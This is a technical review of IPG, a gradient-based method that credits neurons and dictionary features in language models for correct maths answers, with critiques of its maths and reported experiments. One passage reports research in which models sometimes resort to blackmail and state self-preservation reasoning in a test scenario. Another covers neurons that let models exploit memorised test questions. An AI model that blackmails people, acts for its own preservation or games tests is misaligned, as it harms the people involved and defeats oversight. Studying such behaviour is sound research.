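### How IPG computes a score

The procedure below follows the November 2026 version of the paper. Step 5 takes the formula for groups of answers literally.

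1. The researcher chooses a layer and a set of problems. Li and colleagues intervene on layers 20 to 26 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and they tried sets of one to 500 problems.
2. The model writes a group of three or five answers to each problem, by sampling.
3. A rule gives each answer 1 or 0 for correctness, or a reward model (a network trained to rate answers) gives it a graded mark.
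4. The program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. This is the advantage used in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models.
5. The program feeds each answer back into the model with the layer's activations at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their actual values. At each of the ten points it computes the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities.
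6. For each unit and token, it multiplies the average gradient by the activation and by the answer's advantage. It adds up the results over the tokens and averages them over the group.
7. It adds up each unit's scores over all the problems, ranks the units and keeps the highest, for example the top 5% of neurons.

To test the selected units, the researcher multiplies their activations by a factor γ at every token while the model generates new answers. In the published examples, γ is 1.1 for 5% of the neurons and 1.8 for a single SAE feature. After scaling features, the program adds the SAE's error term back so that only the chosen features change.

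In symbols, one answer contributes the following to the score of unit i:

A × Σₜ hₜᵢ × gₜᵢ

Here A is the answer's advantage, hₜᵢ is the unit's activation at token t, and gₜᵢ is the average gradient along the path. Without A, this would be the unit's integrated gradient for the log-probability of the text, much like the whole-text score in the previous section. Multiplying by A turns it into a comparison. If k of n answers are right and the marks are 1 and 0, the group's score works out to

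√(k(n − k))/n × (average sum in right answers − average sum in wrong answers)

where "sum" means Σₜ hₜᵢ × gₜᵢ. Suppose the model answers the lemon-tree problem five times and gets 13 twice. The advantages are +1.22 for the two right answers and −0.82 for the three wrong ones. If a neuron's sum is 0.30 in each right answer and 0.10 in each wrong one, its score is 0.49 × 0.20, or about 0.10. A neuron that supported all five texts equally would score zero. Whole-text scoring cannot make this distinction, so the advantage is a real improvement.

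### New answers at each point, or the same answers throughout

Li and colleagues state that the scores satisfy completeness. They apply the proof for ordinary integrated gradients to the average outcome when the activations are a fraction α of the way along the path, and replace the usual gradient with a policy gradient.

The proof samples texts from the altered model at each α, but the formula for groups uses a single set of answers that doesn't depend on α and computes gradients for that set along the whole path. Li and colleagues promise to release their code "upon the acceptance of this paper", so the formulas are the best available evidence of which procedure they ran. The group formula suggests that they reused the same answers at every α, but the notation is loose enough that it may be shorthand for sampling new ones each time.

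The choice matters even in the two-token example. The table shows h's expected score as h moves from 0 to 2, assuming an exact integral and plain sampling.

| Procedure | Score of h |
|---|---|
| True change in accuracy | 0.267 |
| New texts at every point | 0.267 |
| Single policy gradient at h = 2, times 2 | 0.147 |
| Texts from h = 2 reused, average outcome subtracted | 0.147 |
| Same, also divided by the outcome's spread | 0.380 |
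| Texts from h = 2 reused, nothing subtracted | 0.415 |

With reused texts, the integral gives exactly the same score as the single gradient. The log-probability gradients of good and bad steps affect the score only through their difference, which is 1 everywhere on the path, so the flattening of σ(h) that integration was supposed to correct cancels out. To correct for it, the program would have to sample new steps at each value of h, because reused texts keep the proportions of good and bad steps they had at h = 2.

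Integration over reused texts can still help in a real network. The MLPs and normalisation between the unit and the logits make the logits respond nonlinearly to the unit's activation, and averaging along the path accounts for this. But it misses changes in how often the model generates each text, which are part of the true effect.

Subtracting a constant from the outcome to reduce noise leaves the expected score unchanged when the model writes new texts at each point. This is because the gradients of log-probability average to zero, but they do so only over texts drawn at the point where the gradients are taken. With texts from h = 2, subtracting the average outcome changes what the score measures and reduces it from 0.415 to 0.147 (last row of the table).

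Dividing by the spread also breaks completeness, whichever texts the program uses. In small groups, it makes the score depend on the group's size. With reused texts, the expected score of h is 0.208 in groups of three, 0.270 in groups of five and 0.380 in very large groups. The value for groups of five is close to the true effect only by coincidence. Within a single problem, the division scales every unit's score by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. The factor varies between problems, so it can change the ranking when the program adds up scores over many problems.

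A standard correction for reused texts weights each text by its probability at the current point divided by its probability when the model wrote it. At h = 0, texts with a good step would get a weight of 0.57 and texts with a bad step a weight of 4.19. This restores 0.267 in the two-token example. But in a long answer, the weight is a product of hundreds of ratios, so a few texts can dominate the average.

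Training has a milder form of the same problem, because GRPO computes gradients on answers from a slightly older version of the model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting gradient as a biased estimate of the intended objective. An update usually changes the model's probabilities only a little, much less than a path that starts at zero activations does.

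The sampling settings create a further mismatch, because the score-function identity is exact only if the program differentiates the same probabilities that it samples from. Li and colleagues list a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and a top-p of 0.8, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 80%. In the two-token example at h = 2, the good step already has a probability of 88%, and a right answer after it has 90%. Both exceed 80%, so top-p would remove the alternatives, the model would write the same right answer every time, and h would score zero. The example exaggerates the problem, since a real solution contains many less certain tokens.

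Finally, the proof uses one fixed activation vector, but the activations at the 150th token, for example, depend on the first 149 tokens, which differ from answer to answer. This is easy to fix by multiplying the layer's output by α at every token while the model generates the answer. The scaling doesn't affect the layers below, so the unscaled activations depend only on the text so far, and the same chain-rule argument works with those activations inside the average.

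In the repaired version, a layer's scores would add up to the model's whole accuracy on the problem, because accuracy at the baseline is practically zero. The baseline sets the residual stream to zero at every token, including those of the prompt, so the layers above receive no information about the question.

### When every answer in a group is wrong

Generating new answers at each point gives the right score on average, but it takes ten times as many answers, and many of them don't help estimate the score. If all five answers in a group are wrong, every mark equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero, and so is every unit's score from that group.

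Suppose a solution has ten deciding tokens and is right only if all ten are right. Each token is right with probability 0.98 when the activations have their actual values and 0.50 when they are zero, and the probability changes linearly in between. The right-hand column gives the share of groups of five answers that contain both right and wrong ones.

| Activations, as a share of actual values | Accuracy | Groups with a signal |
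|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 70% | 17% | 60% |
| 90% | 49% | 94% |
| 100% | 82% | 64% |

Near the baseline, a program would have to generate about 80 groups, or 400 answers, to find one group with a signal. This part of the path contributes little credit, because accuracy rises by only about five percentage points over the first half. Noise is a bigger concern, because one lucky answer at the 10% point can give hundreds of units large scores, which take many more groups to average out. The accuracy curve in a real model may look different, partly because normalisation rescales a shrunken residual stream before it enters the next block.

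Reusing answers from the unaltered model avoids the empty groups near the baseline, since the same 64% of groups carry a signal at every point on the path. In this example, the reused answers would give a total score of 0.636 (without division by the spread), while accuracy rises by 0.816. Reuse therefore reduces noise but introduces a systematic error. With groups of three or five answers, that could be acceptable for ranking units, but the scores would lose completeness because they would not sum to the change in accuracy.

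Graded marks from a reward model also reduce the number of empty groups, because five wrong answers rarely get identical marks. But dividing by the spread gives marks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 the same advantages as marks of 1, 2 and 3. If the answers near the baseline are all gibberish, tiny differences in their marks count as much as the difference between a good solution and a poor one.

### Does the formula include the attention route?

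The activation at the 150th token can affect the 151st and later tokens through attention, but the printed formula for IPG pairs each activation only with the log-probability of its own token. This form comes from writing the text's log-probability as a sum in which each token's term depends only on the activations at that position. That is correct for activations after the last attention layer, but Li and colleagues study earlier layers, from which attention can still carry information to later positions.

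The omission would matter most for units that store information for later use. Suppose a neuron is active where the solution states the yearly profit, $7.50, and later layers use that value when the model divides 90 by it. The neuron may have no effect on the next token, which could be a full stop. In that case the formula, taken literally, gives the neuron no credit at that position, although the final answer depends on it.

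The two-token example shows the size of the error when a unit uses both routes. As in the previous section, h also raises the chance of a right answer after a good step, from 0.8 at h = 0 to 0.9 at h = 2, and we assume the rise is linear. The true effect of h is then 0.317. With new texts at every point, pairing h only with its own token gives 0.245. The missing 0.072 is the effect that reaches the answer through attention.

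A real program probably doesn't make this omission. The easiest way to compute the scores is to add up the weighted log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and run one backward pass. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, then follows every differentiable path, so the gradient at the 150th token includes the effects on tokens 151 to 300. To reproduce the printed formula's results, a programmer would have to block the gradients between positions or run a separate backward pass for each token, which would be more complicated and less accurate.

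It remains unclear in both versions how to credit units at positions in the prompt. Carlos's costs and prices appear in the question, and nearly all the units active there can influence the solution only through attention. A backward pass also yields gradients for these positions, but IPG sums only over the generated tokens. If the path also scales the prompt's activations, units active in the prompt cause part of the total effect but receive no score for it.

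### What adding up over tokens loses

IPG gives each unit one score for the whole answer. This suits the intervention, which multiplies a unit's activation by the same γ at every token. For a γ close to 1, the expected change in the average outcome V is approximately

(γ − 1) × Σₜ hₜᵢ × ∂V/∂hₜᵢ

with the gradients at the actual activations. The sum over tokens is exactly what the prediction requires. The average along the path is not, because amplifying by 1.1 never takes the unit near zero.

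Summing a neuron's contributions over a whole solution can hide how they vary from token to token. If a neuron adds 0.10 to the expected outcome while the model sets up an equation and subtracts 0.10 while the model rounds the result, its score is zero. A neuron that contributes 0.10 at one decisive token gets the same score as one that contributes 0.001 at each of a hundred tokens.

Li and colleagues examine timing with a different measure. They divide each solution into eight stages and count how often a selected feature is active in each. Feature 486, for example, responds to planning phrases such as "Let's start with the first step", and feature 7349 to explicit arithmetic. These counts show when a feature is active, but not when it influences the outcome. The separate terms of IPG's sum would measure influence at each token, though with much more noise than the total. Garriga-Alonso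 mentions giving a component a separate dial at each step. The step could also move with the position of a particular token, though Garriga-Alonso thinks this would miss part of the effect.

Summing also gives longer answers more weight. Suppose a neuron raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 compared with the baseline, in right and wrong answers alike. Its sum is 4 in a right answer of 200 tokens and 8 in a wrong answer of 400. With one answer of each kind, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the neuron scores (4 − 8)/2 = −2 only because the wrong answer is longer.

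This error arises when the program reuses answers. If the model writes new texts at each point, the gradients at each token average to zero, so length has no such effect on the expected score. Dividing each answer's sum by its length would also give the neuron a score of zero in this example. GRPO's training objective includes that division, as Zhang and colleagues show, but IPG's formula does not.

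A related problem is that GRPO-style training gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, argue that this limits how well the training can work, and propose weights that also reflect how a model's later token probabilities have changed. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* introduces FlowTracer, which derives token weights by following attention from token to token towards the answer.

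IPG could use either set of weights, since its formula accepts any advantage. The weights could reduce noise by concentrating credit on a few tokens. But unless they estimate how much each token changes the expected outcome, the resulting scores would no longer measure a unit's effect on that outcome. Attention weights show where information could have travelled, not how much each token changes the expected outcome. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest a safer source of detail, reward models or checkers that evaluate each step of a solution.

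### Outcomes other than a right answer

Besides correctness, Li and colleagues try three other outcomes: the answer's length, the number of reflection words such as "wait" and "double check", and whether the WildGuard classifier labels the answer harmful.

When the outcome is answer length, the answers in a group rarely all get the same mark, at least near the actual activations. Close to the baseline they might, if the altered model never finishes and every answer runs to the maximum number of tokens. When answers are reused, using length as the outcome also makes the problem with sums worse. In the example above, the neuron that adds 0.02 to every token's log-probability would score +2 for length, because the longer answer now has the positive advantage. The neuron would appear to lengthen answers even though it has no influence on when the model stops.

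Li and colleagues describe the length experiment confusingly. They define the reward as increasing with answer length, but when they amplified the top 1% of neurons in a small DeepSeek model, its answers became shorter. They also mention reversing the reward to favour concise answers, and presumably did so here. If they rewarded length, the neurons' scores had the wrong sign.

Reflection words are an easier target than correctness, because a unit can raise the count just by making "wait" more likely as the next token. Amplifying the selected units raised the average number of reflection words per answer from 113.9 to 156.5 on 30 competition problems. This shows that the units influence the wording, but not that they make the model check its work. The distinction is important because Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few such words into ordinary text activates many supposed reasoning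 features.

Unlike a single final mark, a count can be split by position, which allows a less noisy estimate of the gradient. An activation at the 150th token can't change the number of times the model has already written "wait". By the rule of Schulman and colleagues, the weights for that token and later ones therefore need to include only the counted words from the 150th token on, and the expected gradient stays the same. Li and colleagues record the positions of the words, but their group formula still subtracts one average and applies one advantage per answer.

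When the outcome is harmlessness, groups without a signal become common again. The model that Li and colleagues tested gave harmless answers to 89.5% of the prompts before any intervention. For a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer, only about one in twenty groups of five answers would contain both kinds. Most of the information about harmfulness would therefore come from prompts that the model sometimes answers harmfully and sometimes harmlessly, and the units that score highest on those prompts may not be the ones that keep the model harmless on other prompts.

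## Measuring a unit's effect by generating again

We can measure a unit's effect on the outcome directly by altering the unit and marking the new answers that the model writes. This regenerated effect is

E = average outcome with the unit intact − average outcome with the unit altered at every token

In the two-token example, E is the true change in accuracy, 0.267. Gradient scores approximate E, but when the path changes a whole layer at once, they match E only if the units interact weakly.

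Generating again measures a unit's effect through both the attention route and the token route, and it requires no gradients. It does require a replacement value, so the experimenter must still choose zero, the mean or another baseline.

### One step or every step

Some experiments alter the model at only one point. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) takes a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same prompt, copies the residual stream from one run into the other at one layer and one token, then lets the model continue generating.

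*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) replaces activations only while the model reads the prompt. The model then writes up to 4,096 tokens, and a checker tests whether the new answer follows an instruction that the unpatched answer broke. The experiment covered 215 cases and every layer of four models, and took at most about a day per model on one GPU. This was feasible because the experiment patched whole attention blocks, MLPs and residual vectors, and generated only one greedy answer per test.

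Altering a unit at one step can show when it matters, but the effects of altering it at each step separately don't add up to the effect of altering it throughout. Suppose two steps decide whether a solution is correct, and a neuron raises the chance of getting each one right from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Both steps must be right | One right step is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the neuron intact | 0.81 | 0.99 |
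| Accuracy with it altered at one step | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy with it altered at both steps | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sum of the two one-step effects | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Effect of altering it at both steps | 0.56 | 0.24 |

A one-step test can also miss an influence that is spread thinly over the text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the start of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations from every possible cut-off point. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more frequent gradually as they included more sentences, with no single sentence responsible. A neuron that influenced the answer in this way would have little effect at any one token.

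### How many answers it takes

Suppose altering a unit raises accuracy from 82% to 84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, we need this many answers in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.02² ≈ 5,500

Every comparison can use the same set of answers from the intact model, but each unit needs its own set from the altered model. Testing all 1,536 residual coordinates in one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model would require generating about 8.5 million answers, or 2.7 billion tokens at 320 tokens per answer.

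Even this many answers is too few for a reliable list. If none of the coordinates had an effect, about 77 would still pass a 5% test by chance. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests prevents most of these errors, but raises the number of answers needed to about 17,600 per coordinate, or 27 million in total. The number needed is also inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a change of 0.2 percentage points takes about a hundred times as many answers as detecting one of 2 points.

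Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the amount of data needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference for each question and then averaging, because differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) removed 512 of the 1,920 attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which then answered 32 mathematics problems 16 times each. Accuracy was 27.7% without the heads that concentrate most on particular earlier sentences, and 37.3% without a comparison set from the same layers. Their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the difference if the two conditions are treated as unrelated. Their problem-by-problem test implies a standard error of 3.8 points. Reaching that precision with unrelated conditions would take about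 3.5 times as much data.

However, several answers to the same question are not independent. The intact model scored 64.1% on 512 answers, with a reported margin of error of 8 points either way. The margin would be about 4 points if the answers were independent, but they cover only 32 problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

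Greedy decoding removes the randomness within each question, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding turns each chance into 0 or 1. That triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average accuracy, and therefore the quantity the experiment measures.

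Another option is to reuse the random numbers. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample each token by adding noise from a Gumbel distribution to every logit and choosing the token with the largest total, which reproduces the model's usual probabilities. Reusing the noise after an intervention gives the text that the altered model would have written in place of the original. In the two-token example, shared noise cuts the variance of the difference between conditions from 0.397 to 0.196, so about half as many answers are needed for the same precision. The reduction is probably smaller for long answers, because once the two texts diverge, the same noise applies to different sentences.

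### Altering many units together

Researchers who regenerate long answers usually alter thousands of neurons simultaneously. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, call their procedure dynamic activation patching. It uses two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. For each new token, the program

1. runs the safety-trained model on the text so far and stores the activations of the chosen neurons;
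2. runs the other model on the same text with those activations in place of its own;
3. appends the token that the patched model produces, and repeats.

Both models read the same text, so every activation has an exact counterpart.

Chen and colleagues chose the neurons whose activations differed most between the two versions. Patching about 20,000 of them, or 3–6% of the total, restored over 90% of the effect of safety training. Llama 2's harm score, where lower is safer, fell from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the safety-trained model. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. This is strong evidence that the chosen neurons have this effect as a group, but it doesn't show what any one of them contributes.

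Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, used the same kind of patching to look for neurons that help a model exploit test questions it has seen in training. They tested blocks of 512 adjacent neurons, which cut the number of tests for Llama 2 7B from about 352,000 to about 690. They then patched 5,000 neurons with activations from the original model. A version that had trained five times on half of the GSM8K test questions dropped from 80.0% to 30.2% on those questions, while a version trained on general instructions went from 20.2% to 21.5%. But a version trained on GSM8K's legitimate training questions also lost 6.5 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the format, but some of the neurons may support real skill.

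Testing coordinates in groups can make a search much shorter. If exactly one of 1,536 coordinates matters, we can test half of them, keep whichever half contains the effect, and repeat. That takes 11 tests, or about 60,000 altered answers at 5,500 per test. But if one coordinate helps and another hurts equally, a group containing both shows no effect. If two coordinates can replace each other, a split that separates them shows no effect in either half.

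Some effects appear only after patching a larger group of neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), patching the neurons most associated with toxic words reduced toxicity only a little, but patching four groups of neurons together matched or exceeded the effect of DPO, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

### When later layers compensate

A unit's regenerated effect can be small because other parts of the model take over its function. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to cause this compensation.

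Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair after removing individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They identify two mechanisms. First, removing a head can change the scaling in the final normalisation step, which strengthens the remaining output. Second, a few neurons normally cancel part of the head's effect, and they do less of this once the head is removed.

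Suppose an attention head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token, but later layers restore 1.4 when we remove the head. The logit then falls by only 0.6. This is the correct measure of the effect of removal, but it understates how much the head contributes when the model runs normally.

The head-removal experiment by Bogdan and colleagues also suggests a lot of redundancy. Removing 128 heads made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, though the margins of error were wide enough that they could have hidden a drop of several points. Removing 256 lowered accuracy from 64.1% to about 50%. Testing heads one at a time would almost certainly have detected no effect.

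### Regenerating from a sentence

A model that reasons in writing can also repair a missing step by writing it later. The methods that deal with this alter sentences instead of hidden units.

Bogdan and colleagues studied ten problems that their model solved 25–75% of the time, using one right and one wrong solution to each. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that replaced it. They then compared the distributions of final answers, counting only replacements with a different meaning. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, so covering every sentence would take about 290,000 continuations. They reduced this number by skipping sentences after the answer was settled.

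In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, but in its 13th sentence it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence starts. Across the dataset, sentences that make plans or express doubt had more influence than sentences that carry out calculations.

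With 100 continuations per condition and accuracy near 50%, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The estimates are even less reliable when few replacements differ in meaning from the original, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases with fewer than ten such replacements.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues measured how many times they had to replace a sentence before its content stopped reappearing. They used a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, with four models, 20 solutions per model and 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four replacements, and their complete absence hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Plans had more influence, but part of that result may come from selection, because continuations in which no blackmail plan ever appears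 are likely to be ones where the model chose another course for other reasons.

They also found that handwritten replacement sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on the final decision, whereas similar sentences the model generated in context had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. Setting a neuron to zero resembles using a handwritten replacement, since it can put the model in a state it would not reach by itself.

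### Chaos, slopes and noise

In the comments on *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, a reader doubted that gradients could describe long generations. A reply said that there is no good way to estimate the average outcome if the process is truly chaotic, but that neurons' effects may be orderly even when the gradient estimate is not.

The first part of this reply is too large a concession. Even if the individual texts differ greatly, 5,500 independent answers are enough to estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point. Sampling also limits how fast the average outcome, V, can change. By the score-function identity, the slope of V is the average of the gradient of the text's log-probability times the outcome minus its mean. The slope's magnitude therefore can't exceed the standard deviation of that gradient times the standard deviation of the outcome.

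Suppose the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the activation has a standard deviation of 0.02. These gradients are uncorrelated between tokens, so their sum over 300 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √300 = 0.35. At 82% accuracy, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.38. The slope of accuracy with respect to the activation is therefore at most 0.35 × 0.38 = 0.13, and raising the activation from 3 to 3.3 changes accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points. This limit doesn't apply under greedy decoding, where a tiny change can switch a token.

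A smooth average can still be hard to estimate. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares policy gradients with a method that randomly perturbs all of a model's weights and observes the outcomes. The noise in policy gradients grows with the number of steps, while the corresponding term for perturbation does not. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) makes the same argument for language-model agents, but notes that perturbation can also become harder on long tasks if successes become rare. According to *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019), policy gradients have lower variance than perturbation when the model's choices are random, but higher variance when they are nearly deterministic.

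These results are relevant to regeneration because, as *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows, perturbing many weights becomes equivalent to finite differences, which compare outcomes before and after a change. But they don't settle which method is better for a single unit, which also depends on how large the alteration is. Continuing the example, the table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the change in accuracy estimated from 1,000 answers. Regeneration uses 500 answers in each condition, and the gradient estimate assumes that the outcome is only weakly related to the gradient.

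| Change in activation | Tokens per answer | Policy gradient | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.3 | 300 | 0.13 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 3.3 | 4,000 | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 0 | 300 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 0 | 4,000 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Regeneration is less noisy than gradients only for the large change in long answers. For large changes, it also avoids the systematic error of extending a single slope too far. But the same 1,000 answers provide gradients for all 1,536 coordinates, while each set of regenerated answers tests only one. It therefore makes sense to rank units with gradients and regenerate answers only for the highest-ranked ones. Testing 20 coordinates at 5,500 answers each takes 110,000 altered answers, instead of 8.5 million for all 1,536. Also testing some randomly chosen low-ranked coordinates would help show whether the gradients had missed important ones.

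## What the experiments on outcome scores found

Li and colleagues usually test IPG's scores by altering the top-ranked units as a group, so most results don't measure the effect of any single unit. Most tests use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with greedy decoding. Besides GSM8K, the main test sets are MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems), AIME 2024 (30 problems from a contest for strong American school students) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each).

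On the lemon-tree problem, amplifying the selected units made the model write ">" where it had written "≥", and it answered 13. Li and colleagues present such cases as examples of more coherent reasoning, but some don't read that way. With one neuron amplified, a small DeepSeek model first counted six r's in "strawberry", then recounted and answered three. Any small disturbance changes some of a model's answers, so the case for IPG depends on the totals across many problems.

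### Switching the selected units off

In the main ablation test, Li and colleagues set IPG's top-ranked dictionary features to zero. They measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500 and its score on AlpacaEval, where the model responds to general instructions and a judge model compares its answers with a reference model's.

| Units set to zero | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 12.1% |
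| Random units | 59.8% | 9.8% |
| IPG's top features | 28.8% | 10.8% |

The model lost 171 of its 315 correct answers on MATH-500, far more than chance could explain. Its AlpacaEval score had less room to fall, but it dropped by only about a tenth of its starting value, so the loss was proportionally much greater in mathematics.

The random control is probably less informative than it looks. The February version of the paper gives the same 59.8% for random neurons, not random features. Random features would hardly be a better control, because only 32 of the 24,576 features are active at a given token, so most of a random set would be inactive. A fairer comparison would use features that are as active as the selected ones.

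The February version also reports that when Li and colleagues suppressed IPG's features, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.4% to 81.7%, a loss of nine questions. If the features were necessary for mathematical reasoning in general, accuracy should have fallen further, since GSM8K problems also take several steps.

Suppressing neurons did more damage. These figures are also from the February version.

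| Model and suppressed neurons | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, none | 82.4% | 63.0% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, most active | 67.8% | 39.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, IPG's choice | 10.7% | 25.0% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 85.9% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most active | 81.9% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IPG's choice | 50.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The neurons IPG selects clearly matter more to these models than the most active neurons do. But the GPQA scores give reason to doubt that suppressing them removes reasoning in particular. A model that can't reason but still picks one of four options is right about a quarter of the time. After suppression, Llama got none of the 198 questions right, so it almost certainly stopped giving answers that the marking program could read. The same failure would lower accuracy on the other tests, and counting the unreadable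 answers would show by how much.

### Amplifying the selected units

Amplification is the more demanding test because improving a model is harder than damaging it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math. A control vector is a direction that researchers compute by contrasting two kinds of prompt and then add to the activations.

| What the researchers amplified or added | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME (of 30) | GPQA |
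|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.4% | 63.0% | 3 | 24.8% |
| Random neurons | 82.9% | 63.2% | 5 | 26.8% |
| Most active neurons | 82.6% | 63.4% | 6 | 25.8% |
| Control vector | 83.9% | 62.6% | 5 | 28.8% |
| IPG's neurons | 84.6% | 65.8% | 6 | 33.3% |
| IPG's features | 84.8% | 66.0% | 6 | 35.4% |

With IPG's neurons, the model answers 29 more questions correctly on GSM8K, 14 more on MATH-500, 17 more on GPQA and three more on AIME. The AIME result is no evidence for IPG, because the model also answers three more correctly with the most active neurons and two more with random neurons.

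Li and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for these figures, such as ±0.65 points for the unaltered model on GSM8K. But GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the choice of questions alone creates an uncertainty of about ±2.1 points. On AIME, that uncertainty is ±10.7 points, while they report ±3.2. Their intervals probably describe variation between repeated runs.

The model answered the same questions before and after amplification, so a sign test applies. At the 5% level, the gain on GSM8K is significant if fewer than about 219 answers (a sixth of the total) changed between right and wrong, and the gain on MATH-500 is significant if fewer than about 51 (a tenth) did. Reporting the number of changed answers would show whether each gain is significant.

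The choice of settings could also bias the comparison with the unaltered model. Li and colleagues tried different layers and numbers of neurons, and they say they report the best configuration for the rival methods. Suppose amplification has no real benefit but flips 100 GSM8K answers at random. The net change would have a standard deviation of 10 questions, and the best of 20 independent settings would show an average gain of about 19 questions, or 1.4 percentage points. Rival methods tried with as many settings would get the same advantage, but the unaltered model would not. Choosing the settings on separate problems would remove this bias.

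Their sensitivity test suggests that the settings matter. They computed the scores from between one and 500 problems and otherwise followed the main protocol, yet accuracy on GSM8K ranged only from 82.8% to 83.6%. The best of these results had 14 fewer correct answers than the main experiment.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons selected by IPG added 17 right answers on GSM8K. They did slightly worse than the most active neurons on MATH-500 (42.4% vs. 43.0%) and slightly worse than random neurons on GPQA (27.3% vs. 27.8%). The features selected by IPG did best on all four tests, with 44.0% on MATH-500 and 29.8% on GPQA.

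Li and colleagues also amplified neurons in Qwen3-14B, which raised its score on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 76.0%, on GPQA from 27.3% to 34.3%, and on AIME from 10 right answers to 12. They don't report a control with random neurons for this model. The comparison needs one because amplifying random neurons in Llama added nine right answers on GPQA.

The gains don't seem to depend on greedy decoding. When Qwen2.5-Math sampled its answers, the chance that at least one of eight was right rose from 93.8% to 94.8% on GSM8K and from 76.4% to 77.8% on MATH-500.

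### Correct answers or answers that a reward model prefers

The large gain on GPQA came with a particular kind of outcome. Li and colleagues compared scores based on right-or-wrong marks with scores based on marks from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The reward model has 8 billion parameters, about five times as many as the model under study.

| Outcome used for the scores | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME (of 30) | GPQA |
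|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 84.15% | 64.2% | 6 | 26.77% |
| Reward model's mark | 84.60% | 65.8% | 6 | 35.35% |

When answers were scored as right or wrong, GPQA accuracy was 26.77%, the same as for random neurons, and MATH-500 gained six questions instead of 14. The second row nearly matches the main results, so those results probably depend on the reward model.

Using correctness as the outcome may have failed on GPQA because the unaltered model scores no better than chance there. If luck decides which of its answers are right, the advantage carries almost no information about which units helped. The reward model can still distinguish a sensible attempt from a poor one. But it may also give higher scores to tidy, complete answers, and on a test where unreadable answers count as wrong, a change of format can raise the test score by itself. IPG permits any outcome, so using a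 reward model is legitimate, but each unit's score then measures its contribution to the reward model's score.

The effects on two other outcomes were small. Li and colleagues scored neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for harmless answers. Amplifying the high-scoring neurons raised the share of harmless answers from 89.5% to 90.3%, and suppressing them lowered it to 85.8%. Amplifying or suppressing the most active neurons instead changed the share by less than half a percentage point. In the experiment on reflection words, the model went from five right answers on AIME to six, too small a change to show that more reflection improved its reasoning.

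### Does the integral help, and does the outcome?

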